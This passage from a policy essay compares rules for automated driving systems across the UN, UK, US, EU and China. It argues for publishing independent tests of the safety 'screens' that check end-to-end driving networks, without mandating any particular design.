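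Another weakness is that the manufacturer specifies the object used in the test. This "smallest relevant object" is the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to, so a car that can't detect a crawling toddler could pass with a larger child-sized dummy. The authority can add scenarios, and it ought to include objects smaller than the manufacturer's choice.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a benchmark like the UN's, based on careful and competent human drivers, and leaves the technical requirements to later rules. It requires neither a proof nor a screen. In the UN talks, British officials have been looking for gaps in the new regulation. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, summarises a September 2026 paper in which they list requirements that the regulation has no provision for assessing. In another paper, they ask what a car must do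 after it has stopped in an emergency, which is the question the Cruise crash in San Francisco raised.

### The United States and China

The United States has no binding federal rule for automated driving systems. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the ordinary safety standards, and the federal government can act when something goes wrong, as it did with the Cruise and Waymo recalls. States can also intervene, as California did when it barred Waymo from its freeways.

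The UN rules won't change this automatically. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country in the 1998 treaty is expected to start its own process for adopting them, and to notify the UN if it decides it can't. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace the state-by-state rules with a federal framework.

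NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance in the meantime. It opened a request for comments on 31 July 2026 and plans to keep it open for a year. Possible chapters include safety cases, construction zones and behaviour after a crash.

China voted for the UN rules and is writing mandatory national standards based on them. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the national standards will add more detailed technical requirements for Levels 3 and 4, where the system does the driving under set conditions. It is too early to know whether they will require anything like a screen.

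Engineers also follow voluntary standards, such as IEEE 2846 on assumptions about other road users. UL 4600, first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should cover but does not set a pass mark for the vehicle's driving.

| Rule or standard | Status in December 2026 | Requires a proof about the network? | Requires or credits a screen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 (1958 treaty) | In its objection period | No | Not required; can count in the safety case |
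| UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (1998 treaty) | Adopted; each country decides how to apply it | No | Not required; can count in the safety case |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force | No | Not required; the manufacturer must describe its fallback |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Passed in 2024 | No | Not required |
| US federal rules | No binding rule; new voluntary guidance in preparation | No | Not required |
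| Chinese national standards | In preparation | Not settled | Not settled |
| IEEE 2846 | Voluntary | No | Not required; lists assumptions a screen could use |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary | No | Not required; can count in the safety case |

### End-to-end networks and retraining

Regulators have begun to ask whether end-to-end networks need rules of their own. In October 2026, Japan proposed that the UN group first identify the problems, then discuss possible requirements and finally consider amendments. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, Japan is concerned that people can't see how such a network reaches a decision, may be unable to reproduce the decision, and may struggle to find the cause of an accident.

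If a screen recorded each proposal, the positions it relied on and the result of its check, investigators could work out whether the screen had missed an object or lacked a rule, but they still wouldn't know why the network made the proposal.

Another open question is what should happen when a company retrains its network. A UN paper on AI in vehicles treats the retrained network as a new version that must be validated and assessed again. The Netherlands has proposed regulating AI by auditing companies' processes, so that each model update wouldn't need a new approval. Audits would be quicker, but the screen's miss rate would still need to be measured again after each update.

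The European Commission has tested simple measures of danger as early warnings, using American recordings of ordinary driving that include 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. Such measures could help regulators spot problems in a fleet before anyone gets hurt, but a car driving in a closed lane with nobody nearby could look safe on both.

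### Publish the tests, but leave the design open

There is a good case for making companies publish tests of their screens. Without these tests, outsiders can't tell what part Waymo's validation layer played in its freeway incidents. Published tests would also help newer companies, which can't match Waymo's mileage but could test a screen on thousands of unsafe proposed actions.

The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026), which represents the officials who license drivers and register vehicles, has asked for something similar. It wants independent experts to review safety cases, and it wants companies to publish summaries, with protection for trade secrets, and to disclose near misses and traffic violations. AAMVA doesn't mention screens, but a screen's test results would fit easily into such a summary.

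A miss rate alone could mislead, so a company would also have to publish the screen's other measures, the software version and how the company chose and labelled the unsafe proposals. Once a test became well known, companies might tune their screens to it. An authority could prevent this by keeping the proposals secret, changing them regularly and publishing only the scores.

Requiring every car to have a particular kind of check would be a mistake. A law that required hand-written checks would rule out learned ones for closed lanes and hand signals, where they are probably most needed. If it required only "a separate check", manufacturers could comply with one that never blocks anything. The law would also be slow to correct. The UN rules took about ten years to write, while NVIDIA released two new Alpamayo models between August and November 2026.

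Many of the people involved prefer rules that don't dictate the technology. AAMVA supports requirements for what a car must achieve but opposes prescribing its sensors or algorithms. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, who leads the university's work on safe autonomy, welcomes the UN rules as "technology neutral". But such rules may leave an authority with nothing concrete to check, as the British list of unassessed requirements suggests.

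A reasonable compromise would be to require tests only from companies whose safety case depends on a screen catching the network's mistakes. Those companies would have to measure how often the screen misses a mistake, let an independent laboratory repeat the test, and publish the result. A company that made its network safe another way could leave the screen out, but would need other evidence for its safety case. NHTSA could recommend this in its planned chapter on safety cases, and anyone can suggest it before comments close on 31 July 2027.
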